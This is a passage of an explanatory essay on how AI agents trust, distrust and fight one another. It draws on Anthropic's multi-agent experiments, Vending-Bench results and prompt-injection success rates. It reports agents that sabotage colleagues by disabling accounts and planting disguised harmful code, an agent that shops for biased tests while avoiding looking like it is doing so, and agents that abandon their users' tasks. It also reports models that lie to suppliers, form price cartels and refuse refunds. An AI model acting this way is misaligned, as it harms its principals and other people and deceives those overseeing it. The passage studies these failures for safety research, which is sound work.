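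Shared software is harder to write without cooperation. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Those on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by keeping mostly to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked heavily on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted, though every model's games were bad.

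### A lying scout and a decisive fact

Two of Anthropic's other experiments tested whether agents trust too much or too little. In one, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it can work this out because a false report will eventually contradict an honest one.

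When the scout lied often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules, one that accepts every report and one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the better rule.

The other experiment is a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists developed to study human groups. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, but individual agents hold further facts that should decide the choice for the right one. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts pointed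 the wrong way. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time.

The listener has to discount one source out of four, and the group has to heed one member out of four. A general level of trust can't achieve both. Suppose an agent follows a lone dissenter with probability t, whoever it is. If the dissenter is lying, the agent is right with probability 1 − t, and if the dissenter holds a decisive fact, it is right with probability t. When a share h of dissenters hold such a fact, the agent's accuracy is

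ht + (1 − h)(1 − t).

When h is one half, this is 50% for every value of t. Raising t from 0.2 to 0.8 raises accuracy with honest dissenters from 20% to 80% but lowers accuracy with liars from 80% to 20%. An agent that could check each claim with 90% accuracy would be right 90% of the time with both groups.

An agent could check whether a claim contradicts what others report. The lying scout contradicts other scouts about things they can see for themselves, while the decisive fact adds information without contradicting anyone's report. The agent could therefore distrust sources that others have repeatedly contradicted, and take new facts seriously if nothing contradicts them. But an attacker who knew this rule would invent facts that nobody else could check, so the agent would also need to ask for evidence, such as a document or a log entry, and consider what the speaker stands to gain.

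Anthropic points to human institutions that make trust conditional in this way. Courts discount the testimony of people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. A trader who manipulates a market risks losing a good reputation, and a dissenting peer reviewer can balance an author's claims. These institutions change what people gain by lying or speaking up, and they give others a chance to correct misplaced trust or distrust, but they don't make anyone a better judge of truth. Agents have few such institutions so far.

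Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can be good at both resisting a liar and using a lone member's facts. According to Anthropic, every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement isn't proof, but they don't act on this unless prompted. A prompt to be wary might have helped the listener, but the results for Peigné and colleagues' instructions suggest that such a prompt could also have made the four agents less willing to accept an unexpected fact.

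Even without distrust, a group may miss the decisive fact because the agent that holds it never mentions it or drops it once the others agree. *The Interaction Tax* reports that different agents reach a consensus as soon as they read one another's work. On open-ended tasks, the first round of interaction made solutions worse 57% of the time, and letting the agents work alone first reduced the problem. But on tasks with clear rules, criticism helped agents correct specific errors and raised success from 0% to 47–73%. For a hiring decision, an operator could require every agent to list what it knows before any agent states a preference. That would bring out the hidden facts without anyone having to judge who is honest.

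### Mistaking a colleague for an attacker

Suspicion does more damage when agents act on it. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same software backend (the part that runs on the server) from Python, each into a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. All three worked on the same machine for up to four hours, and each kept finding that something had undone its work.

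All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. None of the three had a hostile principal or had received anything from an attacker, and each turned hostile only after deciding that the others were dishonest.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and sorted the runs into four outcomes: a truce, in which all the agents agreed on a resolution; a settlement by force, in which one agent locked the others out; a passive ending, in which all but one gave up; and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

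The agents that made peace did so by recognising that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims. Many removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.)

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because both Mythos models often locked the others out before backing down. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster. A truce may also harm a principal. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned the jobs their users had given them. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be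 seen as metric shopping".

Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the researchers deliberately created the conflict, and the agents had enough access to lock one another out. The results therefore don't show how often such fights happen in practice. Anthropic also doesn't say whether Mythos 5 learned to make truces from training aimed at cooperation.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma from the section on self-interested members helps explain why a single misunderstanding can cause so much trouble. Each player earns 2 points a round while both cooperate. Suppose two tit-for-tat players who mean no harm have been cooperating, and one mistakes the other's move for a defection. It defects in the next round, its partner copies it in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each now averages 1.5 points a round.

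A more forgiving version of tit-for-tat overlooks each defection with probability g. Once a feud starts, it lasts for 1/g defections on average, or three if g is one third. Too much forgiveness makes constant defection worthwhile. A player that always defects earns 3 points when its partner forgives and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 2g. Cooperating earns 2 points, which is more only if g is below one half. With these payoffs, an agent in a long-running relationship can forgive nearly half of all apparent attacks without making it worthwhile to attack.

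### Training Claude to resist other agents

Developers can also try to train agents to be less gullible. Some of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent finds suppliers by email, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is the money it has at the end. The test includes adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete with one another.

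Anderson writes that after Anthropic introduced training to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model, Opus 4.7, had training focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

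The new model was more honest but ended up with much less money. Anthropic says it fell for scams more easily and was worse at negotiating with other agents.

| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| At maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| At high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no sign of the deception and power-seeking seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, so Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared is slightly too strong.

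Opus 4.8 also resisted some prompt injections less well. When a model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt by an adaptive attacker succeeded 0.46% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 7.14% against Opus 4.8. For coding tasks, the rate rose from 2.3% to 7.0%. In web browsers it fell from 40% to 31.5%, but testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which puts that model at a disadvantage. All these figures are for models that reason before acting, without additional safeguards. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks removing the training probably caused the decline in resistance. Anthropic doesn't make that connection for prompt injection.

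This comparison doesn't establish that resisting adversaries makes a model dishonest, because the two models may differ in other ways. Futurism reported in February 2026 that the older Opus 4.6 had already formed a price cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that didn't exist. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

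Claude Opus 5 then set a Vending-Bench record but invented suppliers' bids, broke truces and ignored refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It isn't clear whether Fable 5 or Opus 5 had training like Opus 4.7's.

GPT-5.5 is the best counterexample. It earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding customers, although it too took part in price cartels. An agent can therefore compete successfully against tough opponents without lying to suppliers or cheating customers. Claude's behaviour more likely comes from training that rewards an agent for beating its opponents, which doesn't distinguish wariness from ruthlessness. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve the model's business skills while keeping its behaviour ethical.

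Training agents to cooperate also has risks. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinator played an important role in making them defer to other agents. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face described earlier. Anderson also worries that an agent hardened against other agents' influence may hold its current goal more firmly and become harder for people to correct.

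### Should agents or systems presume hostility?

Agents have to be somewhat wary because much of the deception in a population happens in conversation. A spending limit can cap what a buyer loses to a dishonest supplier, but the buyer still has to spot an invented rival quote and negotiate a better price. In an open market, there may be no operator looking after the buyer's interests. Opus 4.8's losses show that an honest agent can do badly if it is easy to fool.

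Having agents presume that everyone is hostile is a poor way to provide that wariness. In the experiments above, this presumption led agents to refuse harmless work and attack innocent colleagues. An attacker can also exploit it. The false warning about Charlie spread on Microsoft Research's platform because agents took an accusation seriously, and agents that expected the worst of one another might have spread it even faster.

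Systems can assume that any member may be hostile without causing these side effects. A PBFT server requires the same number of matching messages whoever sends them, and never has to identify which member is lying. Aiyer and colleagues' backup service penalises members that withhold messages, but the penalty is set in advance by the rules and ends as soon as the missing message arrives. Neither design gives a member any reason to sabotage another.

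Filters and other safeguards outside the model cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. When the model operated a computer through its screen, they cut the rate only from 7.1% to 5.1%. Because some attacks still succeed, a system also needs limits on what a deceived agent can do.

Those limits make it cheaper for agents to be polite. Suppose an agent finds that someone has interfered with its work, and there is a probability h that the other party is hostile. If the agent asks before it retaliates, a hostile party can use the delay to do further damage, D. If it retaliates at once against an honest colleague, the resulting fight costs F. Leaving aside the small effort of asking, it should ask first whenever

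hD < (1 − h)F.

If h is 10% and a fight would waste four hours for each of three agents, F is 12 hours of work, and asking is better unless the delay could result in more than 108 hours of lost work. With backups and narrow permissions, few attackers could do that much damage while an agent waits for a reply. If one message could empty the company's bank account, the agent might have to act immediately, though it could freeze the payment instead of attacking the other party.

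The evidence therefore favours designing permissions, limits and voting rules on the assumption that any member may be hostile, while agents stay cooperative and question claims more closely when more is at stake. An agent can refuse to act on an unverified message without treating its sender as an enemy. A refusal usually delays the work somewhat, and the agent can reverse it once it learns more. An agent also has to cooperate with its peers without simply obeying them, since a request from several peers doesn't change what its principal asked it to do.

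An agent that asks a person about every oddity will soon overwhelm that person, and an attacker could create oddities to cause this. If the agents ask only one another, they may agree on something none of their principals would accept, as in the contest between programming languages. An operator could require agents to resolve minor disputes among themselves and refer a dispute to a person only if settling it would mean abandoning a task or revoking someone's access.

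None of these experiments compared wary agents in a permissive system with cooperative agents in a strict one. A good first test would be to rerun the backend experiment with agents that cannot disable one another's accounts, in a system that lets only one at a time change the shared software. Researchers could then see whether the older models still fought or instead reported that their instructions conflicted.
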